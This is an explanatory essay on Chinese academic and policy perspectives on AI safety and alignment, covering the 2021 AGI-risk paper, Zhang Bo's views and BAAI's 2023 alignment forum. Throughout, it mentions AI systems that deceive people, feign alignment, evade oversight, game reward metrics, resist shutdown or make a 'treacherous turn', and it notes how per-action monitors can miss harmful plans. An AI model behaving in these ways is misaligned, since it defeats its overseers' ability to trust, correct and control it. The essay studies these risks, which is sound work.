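# Chinese academic perspectives on AI safety and alignment in the 2020s

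## The institutions, the vocabulary and how to read public statements

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and alignment research is the part that deals with what AI systems aim at. Both fields developed mainly in North America and Britain. Since about 2020, a number of prominent Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars have taken up the same questions: whether developers can give very capable systems the aims they intend, whether people could lose control of such systems, and what would happen if machines surpassed human minds altogether. They have published technical papers, tested commercial models, given speeches and signed joint statements with foreign colleagues. Most of them work in universities or laboratories that the Chinese state funds or backs, which affects what they can say in public and who listens.

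### Basic terms

Alignment (对齐, *duiqi*) means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what human values require. This is difficult because developers cannot simply write "be helpful" into a program, so they choose something they can measure and reward that. For example, a customer-service program trained to close as many complaints as possible may learn to score well by closing complaints without answering them.

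Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common remedy. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method's weak point is human judgment, because people can approve a wrong answer that sounds right and cannot grade work they don't understand. It therefore becomes less dependable as models grow more capable.

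Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The system need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Preventing people from switching it off would serve the goal of a vastly more capable complaint-closing program, because it can't close complaints while it is off. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

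Three policy terms also recur. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. A red line is a capability or behaviour that developers agree must never be reached or permitted.

### The Western discussion

In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an American analyst writing as Karson knowingly uses "Western" as shorthand for an AI safety community based mainly in the United States and Britain, with smaller numbers in Canada and Europe, whose members constantly move between those places. It includes academics such as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff at the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, campaigning non-profits and, since late 2023, government institutes. Its central worry is that nobody knows how to keep AI safe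 as it grows more powerful. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) says that leading scientists in both Silicon Valley and Shanghai lack this knowledge. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites developers' own reports of systems that deceived people to reach an objective, feigned agreement with human values or got round the mechanisms meant to oversee them. Western scientists disagree about whether powerful AI could threaten humanity and how soon, and some policy specialists regard the subject as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms.

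### The main institutions

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed non-profit institute founded in 2018 to do research and build up the field in Beijing. It was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is also a professor of computer science at Peking University. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-backed and plays a similar role in Shanghai. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and now also chairs a working group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Logogram counts the laboratory among the most active Chinese organisations in safety research.

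Peking University and Tsinghua University, both in Beijing, lead the country in AI. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a major AI laboratory, sits on several of the government's science advisory bodies. Tsinghua has Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. His selective undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, has produced founders of leading AI companies. Tsinghua also has Zhang Bo, who helped set up its AI research group in 1978, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are a main channel for policy ideas in the Chinese system, supplying technical knowledge and news from abroad and often advising senior Communist Party leaders. University presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities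 stay close to national ones.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national body with its own research institutes. Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation, works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. Fudan University, in Shanghai, has a centre for AI governance whose researchers follow the foreign debate closely. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), published for the centre within weeks of the assessment's release, summarises the work of more than 100 experts led by Bengio. Several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and BAAI, have also joined the China AI Safety and Development Association, a national network formed in February 2025.

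Concordia AI, an independent group in Beijing and Singapore led by Brian Tse, documents the field for outsiders. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year and traced a substantial portion of them to eleven research groups. Later editions followed in 2025 and 2026. Concordia also does safety work of its own, including running a platform that evaluates models for dangerous behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, lists a risk-management framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the assessment that the Fudan researchers summarised. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety research therefore comes from people who want more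 of it. This affects the tone of what they write, but it is no reason to distrust the paper counts, which anyone can check.

### How the discussion changed after 2020

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) is an influential account of how these concerns spread, written by a researcher on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Sheehan writes that for most of the preceding five years, outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western worry about extreme risks. The first signs came around 2020, when Yao began to mention the subject in talks. In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper on the dangers of AGI, including recursive self-improvement. That September an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control.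 Sheehan treats the norms as only a hint, because they were not binding and came from a single ministry. The next year's binding rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and were meant to govern what circulated online.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI safety a more prominent subject in China. BAAI held a full day of discussion on frontier AI safety in June 2023, and several senior figures spoke publicly about the risks, Yao most insistently. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee published the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, which called for oversight of AI safety. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that two years earlier he would have heard about the subject in private conversation but seldom in mainstream policy or even technical debate.

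Sheehan's account is better supported on the scientists, because he can cite papers and speeches by named people. For the Party leadership he relies mainly on the wording of documents, and much depends on how one translates a single word.

### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" concerns harm in general, as with aircraft or power stations, while "security" usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) pointed out when Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute.

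The Third Plenum's phrase 人工智能安全监管制度 shows how the translation of *anquan* can change a policy's apparent meaning. The phrase literally means an "AI-*anquan* supervision and regulation system", and its grammar allows either "safety" or "security". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates it as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which suggests inspectors of mines or aircraft, who look for faults that could kill people. Translating *anquan* as "security" instead suggests officials watching for hackers, leaked data and hostile foreigners.

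Sheehan argued to Colville that the phrase appears in a passage on public safety, and that official explanations group AI with large industrial accidents. This is reasonable evidence for the "safety" reading. But Singer and colleagues found that the official explainer refers to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which are quite different concerns from machines escaping human control. The safest conclusion is that by mid-2024 the leadership had placed AI among the hazards a government must manage. We cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the leadership had loss of control in mind.

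*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so English readers can mistake one for the other. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The standard's full Chinese title uses *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it once within "Cybersecurity" and once as "Safety". An English reader who saw only the second half might expect rules against dangerous machines, but the draft mainly concerns content to which the Party objects. Readers can also miss discussions of safety because they are labelled "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper puts Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking's warnings under "security issues", where an English writer would probably have put "safety". "Controllable"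 is ambiguous too. Senior leaders have for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan took the context to mean that China should control its own technology rather than depend on other countries.

Some translators therefore print both words. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding did the same in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, his translation of slides from a research academy under the industry ministry. The list of dangers that follows the word is a better guide to its meaning than the word itself. Ding's text lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of more capable models, and that phrase, unlike *anquan*, is hardly ambiguous.

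### What a public statement can show

Even a perfectly translated statement needs interpretation, because Chinese scientists do not speak under the same conditions as their Western colleagues. According to Logogram, experts who know the system will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and prominent people occasionally repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. It also notes that intellectuals have considerable leeway within their own fields when the leadership has not yet settled its view, so what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think. On this reasoning, a warning that no guideline required is better evidence of a scientist's views than silence about, say, the Party's own use of AI, which shows very little.

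A speech that Yao gave in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai shows how wide that leeway can be. He said that humanity had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than itself, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A drafting committee would probably not have written that sentence. But Sheehan, who spoke at the conference, told Colville that the organisers very much wanted foreigners to attend, and this brings up the main reason some Western readers discount such talk.

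Critics differ in how much they doubt China's discussion of AI safety. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told a US congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected "there is no parallel conversation going on" in China about the risks. Others accept that the conversation exists but see it as a performance meant to persuade foreigners that China is careful, so that they slow down or lower their guard. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined for international audiences, which masks an authoritarian conception of safety at home. In 2025, China Media Project had urged similar caution about Western analysts' claims that the two countries' views were converging.

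By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, finds the Chinese record encouraging. But the sources for MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) include a vice-premier's speech at Davos and President Xi Jinping's address to the 2026 World AI Conference. Officials gave both speeches to international audiences, where there is most reason to suspect them of performing.

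Logogram answers Mahnken's suspicion with evidence about audience. The essay follows three scientists, Huang, Zhou and Zhang, mostly through Chinese-language sources on local platforms. Many of these are speeches given in China to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English or in foreign media. Karson observes that this would be a remarkably incompetent way to fool foreigners, and that the main effect has been on Chinese opinion, since the three are some of the most authoritative voices available to ordinary Chinese readers interested in AI. This evidence refutes Mahnken's suspicion and makes deception of foreigners an unlikely general explanation, but it doesn't establish the purpose of any one English-language statement.

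The reply has limits, some of which Karson grants. A speaker may be insincere even when addressing compatriots. Some experts may talk about AI risk to join an international class of far-sighted technologists, and Karson thinks this is more likely the more recent and less substantial their engagement is. Experts may also have a financial interest. Zhang, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems. The essay also deliberately picks scientists who are among the most vocal, so it cannot show how common their views are. When Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Someone can believe that and still fear a catastrophe, but the result is a reason not to assume that Yao's views are typical of his campus.

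Remler's charge is about how the state uses words, not whether scientists are honest, so the reply doesn't answer it either. The documents only partly support the charge. The first version of an official AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, covered "ideological security", which supports him. It also listed the possibility that AI might compete with humans for control, though China Media Project notes that this came at the very end of a long list. The state's conception of *anquan* appears to include the Western worry but rank it below other concerns. In a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a Chinese think tank with state ties accepted that AGI might bring loss of control, but explicitly gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. If the think tank had only wanted to impress worried foreigners, it would probably have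 ranked the problem higher.

An institution's conduct is a better test of its commitment to AI safety than the tone of its statements. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as there is passion for development, but Logogram points out that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory, by contrast, supports one of the country's largest safety research groups. It also matters whether safety work continues. The research academy whose slides Ding translated launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 with tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI reports that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. Technical detail is another useful sign because it is hard to improvise. Sheehan makes this point about talks between governments,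 where an official's assurance that his country takes a risk "very seriously" means little, but an extended exchange soon reveals whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on safeguards.

These checks can't establish what the leadership itself thinks. Sheehan told Colville that "we don't really know" what senior Party figures understand about AI, and that one has to infer it from the people they listen to. Xi has written Yao a letter of praise, and Gao led the only session that the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, had by then devoted to studying AI. These contacts show that a channel to the leadership exists, but not what passed through it. Gao's session took place in 2018, three years before his paper on the dangers of AGI.

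## What Chinese researchers wrote about general AI before ChatGPT

Gao was the last of that paper's seven authors, who also included Huang Tiejun. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about making AGI safe, and that China lagged behind foreign research on AGI safety. But Chinese scientists had argued in print about superintelligence since at least 2015, including about whether serious people should discuss it at all.

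### Early arguments about superintelligence

In January 2015 Tim Urban, an American blogger, published a popular essay on superintelligence, and a Chinese translation spread on the messaging service WeChat the next month. Urban relied on Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expects a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will far exceed human intelligence. Urban concluded that a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god, and that people could only wonder whether it would be kind. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") whether any of this was science or simply junk. Wang complained that Urban's hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data.

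Huang took the idea much more seriously. In a 2015 essay summarised by Logogram, he asked whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that equals or surpasses the human brain, and found no fundamental obstacle. He thought engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in a simulation, and that the result would have advantages no person has. Electronic devices can be smaller and faster than neurons. Machines can work without rest and in groups of any size, learn from ever larger stores of data, and improve their own design.

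Huang expected AGI in about 2045, and thought exponential progress would show by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. In 2024 he still expected it in twenty years. His argument that a superbrain is possible is better than his argument for the date. If the brain is a physical system, it is hard to see why no machine could ever do what it does, but this doesn't indicate how long it will take to build one. He also expected progress to come from copying the brain, but the systems that have since advanced fastest are language models, which nobody built that way.

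Huang was also hopeful. He thought a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people could escape their physical limits by merging into its further evolution. This is the weakest part of the essay, because greater speed and memory do not obviously make a mind more generous. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Huang admitted that it was still unclear "whether we'll encounter angels or devils" and that he might be too optimistic.

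In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a short article on AGI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhou argued that recent progress had all come from narrow AI, that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a direction for research, and that there were good reasons not to pursue it. Huang defended AGI research in the next issue, replying that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Zhou was recommending restraint five years before the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, which Huang signed despite his earlier defence of AGI research.

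*China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), cites a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 28 years, close to Huang's date, while the median American expected it in 76. Hannas and colleagues also questioned two groups of Chinese AI researchers in 2020. Seventy-four per cent thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. The generalists among them were evenly split between expecting AGI in five to ten years and expecting it to take longer.

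These figures show that many Chinese researchers took AGI seriously, but not whether it worried them. For attitudes, Hannas and colleagues rely on quotations from about a dozen leading scientists, nearly all enthusiastic. They present Huang as an "outspoken advocate" of superintelligence who thinks that human limitations should not restrict technology. They also quote Song Bing, a former banker who edited a book on AI by Chinese philosophers and scientists. She says that Chinese thought, unlike Western thought, does not put humans at the centre, so the arrival of something stronger than humans "is not a problem."

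Hannas and colleagues wrote their report to persuade the American government to monitor Chinese AI, and they chose quotations that show China's research establishment welcoming AGI. But Gao and Huang, who are both on the list, had also co-authored the 2021 paper, in which catastrophe is the default outcome of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Song's generalisation about Chinese thought doesn't fit that paper.

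### The 2021 paper

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded the paper through a project on AI *anquan* and technological self-reliance. The work that officials commissioned included a discussion of machines that might betray humanity.

Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. The first is that people cannot interpret the models. Doctors can estimate statistically how often a diagnostic system is right, but if they don't know which factors it considered, they can't tell whether something irrelevant influenced a particular result. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware, for which Liu and colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because its data had more digits than the hardware could handle, and a Wall Street crash caused by a false assumption in an automated system. The third is "uncontrollability of consciousness". People can control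 the first version of an AGI, but it may then design the rules of its own development, improve itself recursively and advance far beyond human understanding.

Logogram points out that this list roughly matches an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance concerns whether people can monitor, understand and correct a system while it operates, which is harder when the model is uninterpretable. Robustness, which covers the rocket and the crash, concerns whether a system still works safely despite errors, attacks or unfamiliar conditions.

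Specification, or whether the goal designers give a system is the one they really want, fits less well. The complaint-closing program had this problem, but Liu and colleagues think the danger comes from a machine acquiring a will of its own. Later in the paper they observe that an AI told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. They treat this as a difficulty with one of their remedies, not as a separate source of risk.

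Much of the confusion comes from the word "consciousness", which has at least three meanings in the paper, so that the paper warns against consciousness in one sense and recommends developing it in another. In the passage on recursive self-improvement, it means a system's capacity to pursue its own aims and evade human control. Logogram compares this to what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, and scheming, its pursuit of hidden aims. When the paper recommends research into learning methods that would "develop consciousness similar to that of human beings", the word seems to mean the mental structure that lets people learn quickly from few examples. In the discussion of whether an AGI would be a legal subject or somebody's property, the word has its ordinary sense.

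Liu and colleagues' choice of term may explain some of this. They used 强人工智能, "strong artificial intelligence". Hannas and colleagues prefer the common Chinese expression 通用人工智能, "general artificial intelligence", because it doesn't suggest that the machine must resemble a person. The English phrase "strong artificial intelligence" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Liu and colleagues' concept of AGI likewise includes consciousness, values and a worldview, and they imagine that it might become a "machine with a soul."

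### Rules, values and evolution

The remedies for the research stage are better interpretability, strict control of an AGI's underlying values, and common technical standards. Liu and colleagues are most specific about controlling values. They propose a system with a "value network" that learns what is right and an "action network" that decides what to do. They expect the value network to be too complicated to restrict directly, so programmers would add explicit rules to the action network and check every action against them. Separate software would monitor the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if it departed from acceptable values.

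Logogram compares these ideas to Western work on AI control, which looks for ways to use a system safely without trusting it. The comparison is fair, and monitoring is probably the most practical idea in the paper. But checking actions one at a time will not catch a harmful plan whose steps all look harmless. The paper itself later says that it seems impossible to write rules detailed enough for every situation and get them right the first time.

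They therefore also want an AGI to have human values, so that it avoids harm when no rule applies. They call evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to this. A computer would generate rules at random, score them with an evaluation function, discard the low scorers and repeat with the rest. Reinforcement learning would help the system accumulate values from experience. Yet in the next paragraph they write that human values are the product of millions of years of evolution and would be extremely hard to reproduce. They conclude that because the mechanism is adapted to the human brain, it can only be realised through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer.

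Logogram regards the passage as a ramble of related thoughts rather than a serious research proposal, and complains that the authors never explain where the feedback would come from. The second objection is decisive, because an evaluation function that could reliably tell good values from bad ones would already contain most of what the method is supposed to produce.

The sudden change of direction is easier to understand from the sources cited. Liu and colleagues repeatedly cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which reviews several methods for giving values to a machine, including evolution and reinforcement learning, and finds faults in each. They appear to have compressed this review so much that a method and the objection to it read like one proposal. For the claim about whole-brain emulation, they cite Huang's 2015 essay, which helps explain why they ended up with emulation, since Huang's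 route to AGI was to copy the brain.

The paper also proposes basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, and the authors expect this to make models easier to interpret. Logogram replies that nobody can yet interpret any significant mechanism in a deep-learning system, and that a more abstract mechanism might well be harder to understand. In their conclusion, the authors ask that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which seems hard to reconcile with building it to learn how to learn.

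The authors are much more convincing about testing. They describe the relation between people and an AGI as a principal–agent problem, like that between an owner and a manager who knows more about the business. An AGI could adapt its behaviour to its situation, so people could not infer from good conduct in early tests that it would behave well later. They also borrow Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. This argument requires only that the system can tell when its situation has changed and has a goal that cooperation no longer serves. The system need not be conscious in any sense. If the argument is right, safety tests before a model's release can reveal some dangers but cannot prove that there are none.

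Technical standards also work only if people follow them. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already argued in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020) that existing forms of governance would largely fail to contain the risks of strong AI. He expected ethical constraints and company self-regulation to break down, and he also worried about terrorism and the assumption that no area of innovation should be off limits. He proposed creating an academic field devoted to AI risk. Such a field would produce more knowledge about the problem, but it is not clear why companies that ignored ethics committees would follow its advice.

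### Zhang Bo and the systems already in use

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua came to the question of control by looking at the weaknesses of existing machines, whereas Huang began with a future machine that surpasses people. Logogram reports that Zhang divides the history of AI into three generations. The first consisted of expert systems, which applied rules written by people and were rigid and limited. Second-generation systems learn from data and can do much more, but they are not robust, people can't explain their decisions, and their behaviour is hard to control. Zhang wants a third generation that combines the knowledge of the first with the data of the second, along with better algorithms and more computing power.

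He said in a 2022 speech at a conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machine intelligence approached or surpassed their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary."

Zhang means something weaker by "control" than most people who warn about superintelligence do. He means that designers cannot predict or guarantee what a neural network will do, though they can still switch it off. A face-recognition system that fails when someone puts on a pair of patterned glasses is out of control only in this sense. His observation still matters to the larger debate, because if engineers can't guarantee the behaviour of simple systems, they have little reason to expect that they will manage it with far more capable ones.

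Zhang emphasised ordinary dangers. He worried about biased algorithms and about deepfake fraud, which he already considered a significant risk, but he dismissed the possibility that people would misuse AI to create weapons. He distinguished deliberate misuse (滥用, *lanyong*) from accidents (误用, *wuyong*). He recommended legal constraints and public scrutiny against misuse. To prevent accidents, he wanted developers to evaluate systems rigorously, supervise them from research to use, and prepare remedies in case something went wrong.

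Zhang thinks better engineering would not remove the whole problem, because he also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience. If people want machines to become intelligent, he says, they can't make them obey completely and must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative." Freedom to choose the means doesn't have to include freedom to choose the end, however. A chess program picks moves that its programmers would never have thought of, but it still plays to win. Even so, the more freedom a system has over its methods, the less its designers can foresee, and it may use methods they would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

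Zhang has also warned about superintelligence. He expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them, and predicts "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Logogram takes this to mean roughly a combination of lasting goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. On this reading, Zhang fears much the same thing as Liu and colleagues did in their 2021 paper, and has the same trouble naming it. They disagreed mainly about urgency. The paper cites a 2018 article by Zhang for the view that the basic methods of AI were flawed and true AI was still very far off.

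If brittleness is the main danger, however, more general intelligence might make AI safer. Zeng Yi, who led the BAAI group that drew up the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines published in 2019, has argued that narrow systems are risky too, because they are likely to meet situations their designers did not expect, and that some general ability may help them cope. Hannas and colleagues were surprised to find such a prominent advocate of AI safety in favour of general AI. Zeng's argument is plausible for a self-driving car that encounters a fallen tree. But the same general ability might also help a system recognise when people are testing it, and Liu and colleagues thought that good behaviour would then prove nothing.

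## The alignment forum of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI held its AI safety and alignment forum in Beijing on 10 June 2023, a little over six months after the release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the opening talk by video link, and Geoffrey Hinton gave the closing talk. The forum reached a much larger audience than the paper on the dangers of AGI that Huang Tiejun, who ran BAAI, had helped to write two years earlier.

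### The programme in June 2023

The forum was one part of BAAI's annual conference, which began in 2019. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* gives the conference's nickname as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the variety show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in 2023, some online. According to BAAI, a deputy minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening ceremony. Wu also spoke for China at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, he stressed that AI must remain under human control.

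LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a notice published the day before the forum, gives its programme. The forum was to start at 9 a.m. and end with Hinton's talk at 4.40 p.m. Topics included safety research on Chinese language models and how to ensure that large models pursue the "correct" goals. The programme also included the launch of a Chinese edition of a book on alignment. The foreign participants listed included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the writer Brian Christian. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, Zhang Bo, BAAI's chairman Zhang Hongjiang, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. A Chinese news service planned to stream the whole day on Weibo and WeChat.

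Some of the visitors had other engagements in Beijing that week. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) records an event at Tsinghua two days earlier with Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge. Tegmark also spoke at the BAAI conference.

### What the speakers argued

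Altman wanted Chinese researchers to work on alignment. Global Times (2023), a Party-owned newspaper, quoted him as saying that China had some of the world's best AI talent and that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world." He also thought there was little time. Global Times reported his forecast that AGI might surpass human expertise in nearly every field within ten years, and could eventually produce more than some of the largest companies.

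Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), the fullest account of the conference in English, reports that Altman wanted countries to agree on international norms and standards through an inclusive process. He also wanted them to build trust that others were developing powerful systems safely, in a way that outsiders could verify. He admitted that this would be hard, and suggested that scientists start by sharing what they learned about safety, as far as intellectual property rights allowed.

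A company that shares only what has no commercial value may not share very much, because methods that make a model safer often make it a better product too. RLHF, for example, did much to turn language models into assistants that people would pay for.

Altman said that OpenAI's alignment work had brought GPT-4 closer to human values. For later systems he recommended research on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise other AI. For example, one model might write a long computer program and a second might point out suspicious lines, so that a person only has to judge the criticisms. This is meant to address the main weakness of RLHF, that people can't grade work they don't understand, but it works only if people have some reason to trust the second model.

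Hinton, who had recently left Google, was much less confident. He compared ordinary digital computing with what he calls mortal computation. A digital system stores everything a neural network has learned as numbers, which another machine can load if the first one breaks. A mortal system would instead exploit the physical peculiarities of one piece of hardware, so its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed. Hinton had studied mortal computation as a way to run language models with far less energy. He told the audience he now thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had once believed.

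Hinton worried most about deception. A system that is extremely good at deceiving people doesn't need a body, because it can get people to act for it. It could get a building in Washington invaded, he said, by convincing a crowd that they were saving democracy. He couldn't see how to prevent this, and he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent. He had some hope because people build these systems. AI did not evolve, so it might lack the competitive, aggressive goals of our ancestors.

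Hinton called this a fairly small advantage, and it may be smaller than he suggested. A machine without inherited aggression could still resist being switched off if staying on helps it finish its task. Language models also learn from text written by people, who did inherit that aggression.

Yao was more worried about people. In his dialogue with Russell, which Wallstreetcn reported under his Chinese name in *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), he said that humanity had to solve its own problems before it considered how to control AI. He asked how to stop people from building powerful machines to achieve their personal goals at the expense of others. He said that machines might try to change human behaviour, or "more accurately, the owners of machines" might want to, and that complicated programs would hide their intention. He saw a chance to agree on governance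 before anyone created AGI or an arms race began.

Alignment in the narrow sense, where a machine does what its owner intends, doesn't solve the problem that Yao described. If the owner intends to manipulate people, better alignment makes things worse. The usual definition of alignment covers both what developers or users intend and what human values require. The two are easy to conflate when everyone involved means well, which Yao did not assume.

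Russell complained that nobody understands how large language models work, whereas aircraft engineers can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air. He thought such models were one piece of the AGI puzzle, whose final form was unknown, and not AGI themselves. His most urgent concern was competition between technology companies, which had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. Altman, who had opened the forum that morning, ran one of these companies. Russell warned that humans might lose control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

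Zhang Bo has used the word "alignment" differently from Altman. Logogram reports his speculation that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness (自我意识), which he thinks unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as ours. He seems to mean that a fully aligned model would have to resemble a person, whereas Altman meant that it should reliably do what people want. A guide dog does what its owner wants without thinking like a person, so Zhang's objection does not apply to alignment in Altman's sense. Zhang has also called for standards that serve the interests of all humanity while taking account of different moral views. Altman touched on this in his question session, saying that developers needed more input on what users in different countries prefer.

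The conference also included speakers who were not especially alarmed. Tegmark was optimistic about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. He pointed out that a neuroscientist can measure only a few of a brain's neurons at once and must respect ethical limits, while a researcher can examine and alter every part of an artificial network. He hoped this research would eventually lead to systems that people could prove to be trustworthy.

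Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought human-level AI was a long way off. He argued that systems trained only on text could not reason or plan properly and had no knowledge of the physical world. They would need a world model to predict the consequences of their actions. LeCun expected future systems to choose actions that minimised a cost function set by people, and thought this would keep them controllable and free of any drive to dominate. But the forum was about whether people can set such goals correctly. For example, the program that learned to close complaints without answering them was minimising the cost function its developers had set.

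### Why the forum mattered

Before 2023, a Chinese scientist who worried about superintelligence could write an article or raise it in a talk, as Huang and Yao had done. The forum made alignment a main subject at one of the country's most prominent AI conferences, hosted by a state-backed institute. Yao and Zhang Bo are among the most senior computer scientists in China, so a student who saw them on the programme could reasonably conclude that the subject was respectable.

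The forum is also relevant to the suspicion that Chinese discussion of AI safety is meant for foreigners, because foreigners did much of the talking there, to a largely Chinese audience. This doesn't show that the audience agreed with them. Synced describes a packed auditorium and loud applause for Altman, but people may have been applauding him for ChatGPT rather than for his views on safety.

The state press quickly took up the theme. On 29 June, Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) opened by stating that AI systems must be "aligned with human intentions and values", then reported Altman's talk. Because the article was in English, it is better evidence of how officials wanted to present China abroad than of what they told Chinese readers.

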